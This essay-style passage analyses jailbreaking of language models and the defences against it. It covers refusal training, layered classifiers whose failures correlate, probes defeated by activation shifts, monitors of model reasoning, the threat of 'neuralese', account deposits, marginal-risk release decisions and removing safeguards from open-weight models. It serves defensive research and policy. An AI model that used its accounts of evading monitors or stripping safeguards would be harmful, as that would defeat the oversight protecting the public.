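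Developers have better information in other respects, since they see every attempt on a hosted model while attackers see only the replies. During training, GPT-Red could often inspect everything the defender did and the probabilities behind the words it chose, which gave it much more information than an outsider would have. Developers can also search for weaknesses before release, and their tools may find the same ones that attackers would. Outside researchers independently discovered the class of attack that GPT-Red had found against GPT-5.1, and people in the 2025 competition used something similar. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this kind of overlap helps the defender.

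The defender's hardest task is to make safety training generalize, since an attacker needs only one approach that the training didn't cover. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter model with a version that had extra safety training. The training cut the success rate of attacks written by another AI model from 98% to 75%, but the success rate of a method that uses the target model's parameters rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only the first kind of attack would have missed that increase.

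Attackers also have to generalize if they want a reusable jailbreak. The attacks that GPT-Red tailored to one defender often failed on others. Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that attacks prepared on open-weight models now carry over less well to closed ones, because companies' training methods have diverged. He worked on robustness for a decade and thought for most of that time that the problem was unsolvable. He now thinks that defense has the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over a long conversation, provided the developer uses the right technology, because the attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. His argument is much weaker for short answers and for requests that look legitimate.

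Automation therefore probably helps a developer that keeps testing and retraining more than it helps the people attacking that developer's newest model. It may hurt other developers. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that beat the most robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and Xu and colleagues found that several attacks succeeded more often on the model they were copied to than on the one they were made for. An attacker with access to a strong model can use it to prepare attacks on a weaker one, whose developer may lack the staff or computing power to respond.

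## Whether defenses based on refusal can last

If each round of retraining only delays the next jailbreak, developers may be wrong to depend on refusal at all. The pessimists' argument runs as follows:

1. Attackers can break every refusal-trained model at some cost.
2. Automation keeps lowering that cost.
3. One reusable success is enough for serious harm.
4. Developers therefore cannot rely on refusal.

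How well defenses based on refusal hold up depends partly on whether "refusal" means only the model itself declining or any layer blocking the answer. A tester who gets no harmful answer may not know which layer stopped it. Artificial Analysis's new safety index separates refusals by the model from blocks by the developer's service.

### Whether attackers can break every model

There is strong evidence that attackers can bypass refusals in some models. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked the model, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% of requests that used a single short, reusable jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

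Some developers' refusal training is much better than this. Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the best models have become hard to jailbreak even when FAR.AI tests them without any external safeguards.

The premise also holds in the broad sense. UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, including those with layered defenses. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of FAR.AI's fixed set of jailbreaks, but Gleave says his team can still find universal jailbreaks in models like these, usually after weeks of work. Some of those jailbreaks would get the attacker's account banned.

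However, the premise doesn't specify how much effort or money an attack takes. It covers both copying a few lines of text and paying experts for weeks, but only the second would stop most amateurs.

### Whether automation keeps lowering the cost

Attacks on a model become easier if its developer doesn't update its safeguards. A public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on V4-Pro without changes, so attackers didn't need to find a new one.

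A new attack method can also make a defense look much weaker. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, protected a small open-weight model with a separate classifier and attacked it with automated search. Their main attack succeeded 3% of the time, while a different kind of attack succeeded 19% with about a thirtieth of the search budget.

The best-defended models have become harder to break even as attack tools have improved. UK AISI found a fortyfold increase in the effort needed to break safeguards in biology. Automation makes a given set of safeguards easier to attack, but developers can make attacks harder again by changing the safeguards.

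Developers can update external layers faster than the model itself. Gleave points out that retraining the main model is slow and expensive, while retraining a classifier is cheap. Refusal training also has trouble with long conversations. Developers have mostly trained on short ones, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length, so training can cover only a tiny share of them. An output classifier avoids part of this problem because dangerous instructions look much the same after a long conversation as after a short one.

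The second premise is therefore more plausible for refusal training alone than for a full set of safeguards that the developer keeps updating.

### Whether one success is enough

Only one member of an organized group needs to find a working jailbreak, because members can easily share it. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Cambridge researchers found that the terrorist group Boko Haram has used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and has trained its members to jailbreak the models.

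How much harm a jailbreak does depends on how long it keeps working. Gleave compares jailbreaks of the best-defended models to zero-days. An attacker can use one quietly against a few targets, but using it against millions would attract attention and lead the developer to fix it. If a model's only defense is refusal training, a jailbreak may work until the next model is released or, as with DeepSeek, longer.

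Companies also disagree about which jailbreaks are worth fixing. Gleave describes reporting what FAR.AI considered a severe universal jailbreak to one developer, which replied that the problem wasn't on its roadmap, while another developer treated the same kind of output as an emergency. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks, with criteria similar to those in Anthropic's draft.

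The third premise is too weak in one respect. An attacker who lacks a single step in making a weapon may need only one answer, so a jailbreak that works once would be enough. For this reason, Gleave thinks testers may pay too much attention to universal jailbreaks. But for a project that needs months of help, the attacker has to find a jailbreak and then keep using it without anyone noticing.

### Why Gleave and Davies disagree

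Gleave, who used to be pessimistic, now calls the problem of preventing detailed harmful assistance over many messages "defense dominant with the right technologies." Earlier research on robustness was mostly about classifiers, where an attacker had to cause only one mistake, by changing an image too slightly for a person to see. An attacker who wants help with a weapons project needs the model to understand the harmful goal and keep helping, and needs every monitor to miss it.

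If a monitor has a 2% chance of noticing something wrong in each message, it will probably miss any particular message, but the chance that it misses all of a hundred is 0.98^100, or about 13%. An attack that needs every message to get through fails if the monitor catches any one of them. This reverses the usual complaint, made by the blogger jeybird248 in *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, that an attacker needs only one way through while the defender has to block them all.

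The calculation assumes that each message gives the monitor an independent chance to detect the attacker. If a jailbreak hides the nature of the whole conversation from the monitor, sending more messages doesn't raise the attacker's risk of being caught. But long projects are hard to disguise completely, because even though a question about one chemical reaction may look innocent, questions about hiding the fumes from the police look suspicious.

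Davies said in December 2025 that the field is "a long way from cracking it." He said this because he expects determined attackers to keep matching defenders' progress, as his own team has. That was before the release of the models that resisted FAR.AI's test, but UK AISI has since found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 as well.

Gleave and Davies disagree less than they seem to. Gleave agrees that a persistent expert with enough resources can break any current model, and that today's safeguards probably wouldn't stop a state or a rich criminal gang. Davies agrees that some safeguards have improved greatly, and his claim is about dedicated adversaries. Gleave is probably right about most attackers who need long, detailed help from a well-defended model, and Davies about the few who have the resources to keep looking for new methods.

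Gleave expects people to put more work into breaking models as the models become more capable, because success will be worth more. If a successful cyberattack becomes ten times as valuable while safeguards become only five times as expensive to break, more attackers will find the effort worthwhile, even though the safeguards have improved.

Gleave's optimism also doesn't extend to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Someone who asks for a security test of a program may never reveal a harmful goal, so the monitor has nothing to detect. He thinks developers have to allow many such requests and accept that some people will abuse them.

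### The arithmetic of layers

Much of the case for optimism rests on using several layers of defense. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is as good as a single layer that stops 99.9% of attacks.

Shared weaknesses can undo most of this. Suppose a share *s* of attacks gets past all three layers for the same reason, while the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer still misses 10% overall, the share that gets past all three is:

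*s + (1 − s) × [(0.1 − s)/(1 − s)]³*

| Attacks that exploit a weakness common to all layers (*s*) | Attacks that get past all three |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

If all the layers share a weakness that affects only one attack in a hundred, the defense fails about eleven times as often as multiplying their failure rates suggests. The weakness would also be hard to spot by comparing the layers two at a time, since the correlation between any two layers' failures would be only about 0.09. The average failure rate also understates the danger, because an attacker who finds one of these attacks can use it repeatedly.

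For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed give an exact formula. If the layers miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of attacks and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

*p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]*

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss 1% of them if the correlation between their misses (*ρ*) is 0, 5.5% if it is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two AI judges checking the actions of AI agents each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A judge and a set of fixed rules, by contrast, failed almost independently.

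Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked combined layers. Based on separate tests of six fairly weak layers, they expected attacks to beat the combination 47% of the time. Attacks actually succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the best layer alone, so combining the layers gave less than half of the expected improvement. None of the pairs they tested from these layers did better than its stronger member. Adding their one strong classifier cut the success rate to about 2%, but that classifier alone held it to 3%.

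The assembled layers also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test questions, more than the 60% predicted from testing the layers separately. This supports jeybird248's warning that stacking defenses also stacks their drawbacks. However, these were small, older models with simple defenses, and Anthropic's much lower refusal rate on real traffic shows that refusal rates don't have to be so high.

Giving defense layers different designs may not make their failures independent. In the same experiments, much of the overlap between failures arose because some harmful requests were easier than others to get answered, whatever the attack. Two runs of one attack against the unprotected model agreed about as closely on which requests got answered as any two defenses did. So a developer could replace one of two similar monitors with a very different one and still find that both fail on the same requests.

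Gleave concludes that a few strong defenses are better than many weak ones. He thinks that almost any well-built layer might catch 80% of attacks on its own, and that each further layer adds less.

### Monitors that fail together

Probes take little compute to run, and they can detect a disguised request that a smaller, separate classifier couldn't interpret. Timm and colleagues recommend probes partly because they may be harder to bypass than a filter that reads only text.

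But several probes that read the same activations can all fail at once. If a jailbreak makes the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one, every probe may miss the request. The model's own refusal may fail too, because it depends on the same internal processing.

Alotaibi and Ahmed saw a probe fail in this way. It correctly ranked pairs of ordinary harmful and harmless requests about 93% of the time, but it blocked only 30 of 800 attack prompts because the attacks had moved its scores into the range for harmless text. A second probe, which read an earlier stage of the same model's processing, blocked none of the attack prompts, while the separate classifier blocked 786.

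How a developer connects the layers also matters, because their miss rates multiply only if each layer can block an answer by itself. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, the second check examines only what the probe flags, so an attack succeeds if it evades either one. If the probe misses 2% of attacks and the second check misses 5% of those it examines, the two together miss about 7%. The developer therefore has to make the probe oversensitive, and even then the system provides less protection than two independent barriers would.

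Gleave's team can usually jailbreak a model, but finds it very hard to stop the model from describing the harmful task in its reasoning. The description is often in plain language even when the attacker has disguised both the request and the answer. If Gleave could have only one layer of defense, he would choose a monitor that reads the reasoning and the answer together. His second layer would be training the model to reason about whether to refuse, which improves the model's decision and gives the monitor more to read. If the model decides to help with anthrax because the user claims to work for the government, the monitor can reject that justification.

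Monitoring a model's reasoning works only while the model reasons in words that people or other models can follow. A developer could instead train a model to do its intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers, which researchers call "neuralese," and a monitor that reads text would have nothing to check. At a FAR.AI workshop, someone proposed that companies tell each other before they train such a model, without revealing their methods. Even this met resistance, because companies feared giving away trade secrets. A safeguard that many developers now depend on could therefore disappear for commercial reasons, even if no attacker defeats it.

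### Safe completions as an alternative to flat refusal

Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request, which the attacker writes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the problem with a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. The user might be preparing a holiday display or building a bomb. The o3 model, which had refusal training, answered in full, but it refused when OpenAI asked for the same information in more suspicious wording.

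With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method that focuses on the safety of the model's answer instead of the user's request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes three kinds of response the model learns to choose between. It answers harmless questions fully and gives only general guidance when details would be dangerous. If it can't help safely even in part, it declines, explains why and suggests alternatives.

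During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how helpful the response is (*h*) and another how safe it is (*s*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

*reward = h × s*

The table applies this to the fireworks question, with invented scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General guidance with a little too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
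| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Safety standards and advice on whom to ask | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The model gains nothing from a dangerous answer, however helpful, and little from a bare refusal.

OpenAI used real ChatGPT requests to compare two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Human reviewers found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons, less helpful in 30%, and equally helpful in the rest.

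GPT-5's mistakes also tended to be less harmful. When it gave an unsafe answer to a biology question, the potential harm was moderate or high 15% of the time, compared with 43% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement.

Safe completions weaken the argument against refusal because an attacker gains less by lying about the purpose of a request. But the model still has to recognize which details are dangerous, and a jailbreak can interfere with that judgment too. An attacker might also be able to combine several partial answers. Yuan and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks in this comparison, so their results are better evidence about ordinary use than about determined attackers. Even a licensed fireworks technician gets no numbers from GPT-5 and has to look them up elsewhere.

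Safe completions also make robustness harder to measure. Some researchers count a jailbreak as successful if the model begins by agreeing to help, even if it then gives only a safety lecture. This exaggerates the attack success rate, so FAR.AI's graders check for specific harmful content instead.

### Raising the cost of repeated attempts

Even attack success rates as low as those Gray Swan measured give little protection if an attacker can keep trying. Account bans are supposed to prevent repeated attempts.

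Gleave considers account bans weak currently because new accounts are cheap. Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to open Claude accounts, but he says everyone he knows there has one, and resellers trade them on a large scale. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 before an account can use the newest model. An attacker who is banned before spending the deposit would lose it.

Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 1,000 attempts at 10 cents each, or $100 in total. If the developer requires a $500 deposit per account and bans each account after 20 attempts, the attacker needs 50 accounts and loses $25,000 in deposits. This makes the jailbreak about 250 times as expensive, although the model is no better at refusing. The deposit's usefulness depends on how quickly the developer detects the attempts. If the developer takes 200 attempts to notice each account, the attacker needs only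 five accounts and loses $2,500.

A deposit is also less intrusive than an identity check, since the user can stay anonymous. It would still exclude some students and hobbyists, and a wrongful ban would be much more serious, so the developer would need a good appeals process. It would do little against an attacker who uses a stolen account, because the victim pays, or against one who buys a working jailbreak and needs only a few attempts.

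Some users reach models through intermediary services that sell access to many companies' models. FAR.AI does much of its research this way, and Gleave doubts that the models' developers know who is sending the requests. An intermediary could pass on a consistent pseudonym for each customer. The developer could then ban one customer without blocking the rest, and answer more dual-use requests from customers with a long, harmless record. Gleave regards this as an engineering and business problem that needs no research breakthrough, but it requires competing companies to cooperate.

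### What refusal can still do

The first premise of the pessimists' argument is true, but whether the second and third are true depends on the developer and the kind of harm. Together, the premises show that developers can't rely on refusal alone to stop a determined, well-funded attacker, though refusal may still be useful as one layer among several.

Refusal training by itself deters casual misuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly every direct request, so someone who asks in anger or out of curiosity and doesn't look for a jailbreak will usually get nothing. This matters because such people probably far outnumber skilled attackers. Refusal training offers much less protection once a simple jailbreak becomes widely known.

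Refusal also creates chances to detect attackers, provided that someone is monitoring the refused attempts. If each refused attempt has a 1% chance of leading to a ban or an investigation, an attacker who fails 50 times has about a 39% chance of being caught, and one who fails 500 times is almost certain to be. A model that refuses more reliably forces attackers to make more failed attempts. The developer may also learn about a new kind of attack before anyone succeeds with it.

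Finally, refusal delays misuse. Gleave expects safeguards mainly to give the rest of society time to prepare, not to prevent misuse completely. In cybersecurity, defenders could use that time to repair old software, partly using AI. In biology, AI might speed up vaccine development, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccines. A six-month delay would help a hospital that installs security updates within days, but would be of little use to one that takes more than a year, as Gleave has heard some do.

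## Deciding on release when attackers can choose among models

If safeguards mainly delay attackers, a developer has to judge which attackers they will delay, and for how long, before it releases a model. That depends partly on other companies' models, because an attacker can switch models if one refuses.

### The harm a release adds

A release adds harm only through attackers who can afford to break the new model and can't get equal help more cheaply elsewhere. Suppose an attacker with budget *B* could already do harm *v* with the best help within reach, whether from another model, a textbook or a hired expert. The new model costs *c* to break and would let the attacker do harm *w*. Then:

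*added harm = w − v if c ≤ B and w > v, and otherwise 0*

Adding this up over all would-be attackers gives the marginal risk of the release.

Suppose Model A is already on the market and costs $300 to break. Another company is about to release Model B, which costs $14,200 to break. The first figure is close to FAR.AI's for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second is close to its lower bound for the two models that resisted its jailbreaks, which we treat here as the actual cost. The attacker has $1,000 and, for simplicity, can do no harm without a model.

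If the two models are equally capable, and either would let the attacker do one unit of harm, the attacker breaks Model A for $300, and releasing Model B adds no harm. That would be true even if Model B had no safeguards, though the attacker would save $300. Model B's safeguards therefore matter only against people who can't spend $300.

Now suppose Model B is far more capable and would let the attacker do ten units of harm. The attacker doesn't have the resources to break its safeguards, so the harm stays at the one unit that Model A makes possible. Without those safeguards, the harm would be ten units, so they prevent nine.

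The table shows the harm that releasing Model B adds for attackers with three different budgets.

| Attacker's budget | Equal models, B has safeguards | Equal models, B has none | B more capable, has safeguards | B more capable, has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| $20,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Strong safeguards therefore matter most on the most capable models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model." That is true when the models are similarly capable, but not when the better-safeguarded model is much more capable, because a weaker model can't substitute for it. A developer also has to compare models separately for each kind of harm. Grok 4.5 was cheap to break for cyberattacks, but FAR.AI found no universal biological jailbreak for it, so its availability doesn't justify weak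 biological safeguards on another model.

The rule is a good way to estimate the effect of one release, but it is a poor guide to what several developers should do together. Suppose three equally capable models each cost $300 to break. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds nothing for an attacker with $1,000, because the other two are available. Yet if all three developers raised the cost to $14,200, that attacker would get no help from any of the models.

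### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Marginal risk was the main issue in the US government's restriction of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the release, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

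Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

This is a good argument about the flaws Amazon reported, but the same technique might still have uncovered harder ones. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the result. But the company says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

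Anthropic has since built the comparison into its draft scale for grading jailbreaks. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond what their existing tools provide, it gets the lowest grade, however widely it works. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

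Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Fable 5's classifiers. It wants them to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It is much less concerned about flaws that other models can find, although the classifiers still block many of those searches as a safety margin. The boundary between the two has to move whenever other models improve, and open-weight models matter most because nobody can withdraw them.

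### How long a safeguard buys time

Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals with very little effort. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs* reports that further training on 51 examples made Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters far more willing to answer dangerous biology questions.

The toolkit scores a model by multiplying the share of such questions it can answer correctly by the share it will answer. Suppose a small model can answer 40% correctly and a large one 80%, and removing the safeguards raises the share each will answer from 5% to 90%. The small model's score rises by 0.34 and the large one's by 0.68. This is why removing safeguards added more danger in the experiment as models grew. The knowledge test was multiple-choice, though, so the scores are a weak guide to what someone could do in a laboratory.

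In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), safeguards barely interfered with the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, and the testers simply asked again. An attacker's main cost is therefore running the model, which is cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled.

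UK AISI measured how far the open-weight models trailed closed ones by looking for closed models that performed about as well. It used 70 short cyber tasks and several simulated networks. Attacking the main network requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with closed models released 4 months earlier | Level with a closed model released almost 7 months earlier |
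| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with a closed model released 5 months earlier | Below a closed model released 7 months earlier |

UK AISI concludes that leading open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. The networks also had no active defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

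Once an open-weight model is as capable as a closed one, the closed model's safeguards no longer keep much from attackers. Suppose the safeguards prevent $10 million of harm a month until then. If the open-weight model takes eight months to catch up, the middle of the earlier range, they prevent $80 million of harm. If it takes five and a half months, they prevent $55 million, almost a third less, even though they are as hard to break as before.

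The lag may be longer after a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would have produced an open-weight model of equal ability between August and November. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match that jump. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was still well behind. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. In another test, the leading models gained full control of the target program in about half of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

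However, averages can hide what a persistent attacker could achieve. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any scenario in one set of long cyberattacks. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now done so too. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can make repeated attempts.

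The lag may depend partly on how well closed models resist distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI Safety Newsletter reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 29 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. When a request looks like distillation, Fable 5 passes it to a weaker model. If this works, it could lengthen the lag, and every other safeguard would then protect for longer.

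The rule also applies to the developer of an open-weight model, but that developer has to compare its model with what attackers could otherwise use for years to come, not only on the day of release. If attackers can already break an equally capable closed model for $200, releasing the weights adds little harm at first. But the closed model's developer can repair its safeguards the following month, while the open-weight model will remain available.

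### Defenses that don't depend on refusal

Refusal is easy to remove because the withheld knowledge is still in the model. Filtering the training data keeps the model from learning it in the first place, so a jailbreak can't extract it. In terms of the rule, filtering lowers the harm an attacker could do with the model rather than raising the cost of breaking it, so it works against rich attackers as well as poor ones.

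The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material about biological threats, then tried to teach them that material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses had withstood, and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

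This is far better than a safeguard that 51 examples can remove. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so they would still help an attacker who has the right documents but needs help understanding them. The models were also small, and larger ones may be better at working out what the filter removed.

Filtering seems much less promising for cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers on making a biological virus more dangerous without losing many customers. But a model that understands code well enough to repair it can usually also find flaws in it, so filtering out that understanding would remove much of what customers pay for.

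Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in the model but tries to make the safeguards hard to remove. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the model so that the retraining fails. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues then showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to the attack could defeat such defenses. An attacker can make as many attempts as they like on a downloaded copy without the developer noticing.

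Filtering is the more convincing of the two, at least for biology, but neither has yet made it safe to release the weights of a model as capable as the strongest closed ones.

### Restricted, filtered and verified access

Anthropic has tried three ways of releasing models with dangerous cyber abilities. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

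Restricting access makes the model hard for almost every attacker to reach, no matter how well it refuses harmful requests. When Anthropic later widened the program, it said that Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for general release.

More organizations also mean more accounts for an attacker to steal. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions an expansion to about 150 new organizations, which would bring the total to roughly 200. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account. The chance of at least one such loss in a year would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Even careful organizations get hacked, so Anthropic has to monitor how trusted users behave as well as check who they are.

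The second approach came in June, nine weeks after the first, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. This is a clever design under the decision rule because Opus 4.8 was already available, so attackers gain nothing new from requests that the classifiers catch. More than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8.

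The change was fast partly because Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch, but also because it accepted very broad blocking so that it could release the model sooner. Broad blocking let Anthropic release the model without distinguishing precisely between dangerous and harmless requests, which is a smaller achievement than solving the problem it had described.

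Some requests can't be sorted into legitimate and malicious by their content. Penetration testing, in which security workers break into a system with its owner's permission, looks the same as a real intrusion. Anthropic blocks penetration testing in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it trusts. The third approach is therefore verified access. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three access tiers, with less blocking than ordinary users face.

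OpenAI reached a similar arrangement from a more open starting point. Neowin contrasts Anthropic's restriction of Mythos with OpenAI's decision to give thousands of developers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work. IT Brief New Zealand describes three levels for the next model:

- Standard GPT-5.5 is for general use.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber refuses vetted defenders less often, but still blocks such things as stealing passwords and attacking other people's systems.
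- GPT-5.5-Cyber is the most permissive and is for specialized work such as authorized penetration testing.

Verified access is the most promising of the three approaches for dual-use work, because it uses information that isn't in the request. Its main drawback is that companies have to decide whom to trust. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) warns that this gives AI companies power over which defenders get the best tools. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may find it harder to prove what they do than a bank with a security department would.

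### What developers' frameworks require

Leading developers publish frameworks that specify which abilities require stronger safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version of that framework required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm before OpenAI could release such a model. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

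Neither document set a minimum cost for a successful attack, so each company had to judge what was sufficient. For Fable 5, Anthropic's evidence included more than 1,000 hours of outside testing through a reward program, which produced no universal jailbreak. That is useful evidence, but another company could meet the same wording with much less testing.

Both documents also allowed for marginal risk by letting the company lower its own requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. This is reasonable for one company, since strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help from a rival's model. But one careless release could then lead several companies to weaken their safeguards.

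Governments have begun to add their own checks. Anthropic has committed to giving US agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so the agencies can test both before a broad release. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, beginning with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

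### A common minimum

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is meant to address the problem of several developers each pointing to another's weak model. Timm and colleagues require a model to resist a defined set of common jailbreak techniques, and readily discoverable combinations of them, in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Developers can meet the standard with defenses that other companies have already publicly described and deployed. A model doesn't have to be the very newest to meet it, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also resisted the whole set of jailbreaks.

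Suppose that of 1,000 would-be attackers, 600 can spend less than $300, 300 can spend between $300 and $14,200, and 100 can spend more. Models A and B are equally capable, but breaking the safeguards costs $300 for Model A and $14,200 for Model B, so 400 attackers can get help from Model A. If Model B's developer raises its cost to $100,000, those 400 can still use Model A. If Model A's developer instead raises its cost to $14,200, only 100 attackers can get help from either model. When models are about equally capable, improving the worst safeguards protects the public much more than improving the best.

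FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, use it to decide which models need the most testing, and refer to it in international agreements. Procurement seems the most practical option, because a government can require the standard in its contracts without a new law, and large contracts give developers a reason to comply.

As a policy, though, the standard has gaps. It leaves out adaptive attacks, so a developer could pass by training against the known techniques alone. It also has no check for over-refusal, so a government that adopted it should add a test of whether models answer legitimate requests. FAR.AI tests models for many of the developers it ranks, so an official version would be more credible if several independent organizations could run the tests.

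The standard's largest gap is open-weight models, because users can switch off the filters and monitors it depends on. Even if every closed model met the standard, attackers could use open-weight models that are some months behind. The standard could therefore keep attackers from the newest abilities only temporarily.

### Reporting jailbreaks without helping attackers

A common minimum would work better if outsiders could report the jailbreaks they find. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with specific channels for these reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws.

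For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, even OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to join a program and sign a confidentiality agreement. These agreements can bar researchers from discussing a jailbreak after the company has fixed it. They also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open, though it doesn't pay researchers. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

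Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria and narrow their confidentiality agreements. They also propose an independent clearinghouse, which would grade each report, notify every affected company at once, and allow publication after a limited period for repairs. It would be modeled on CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

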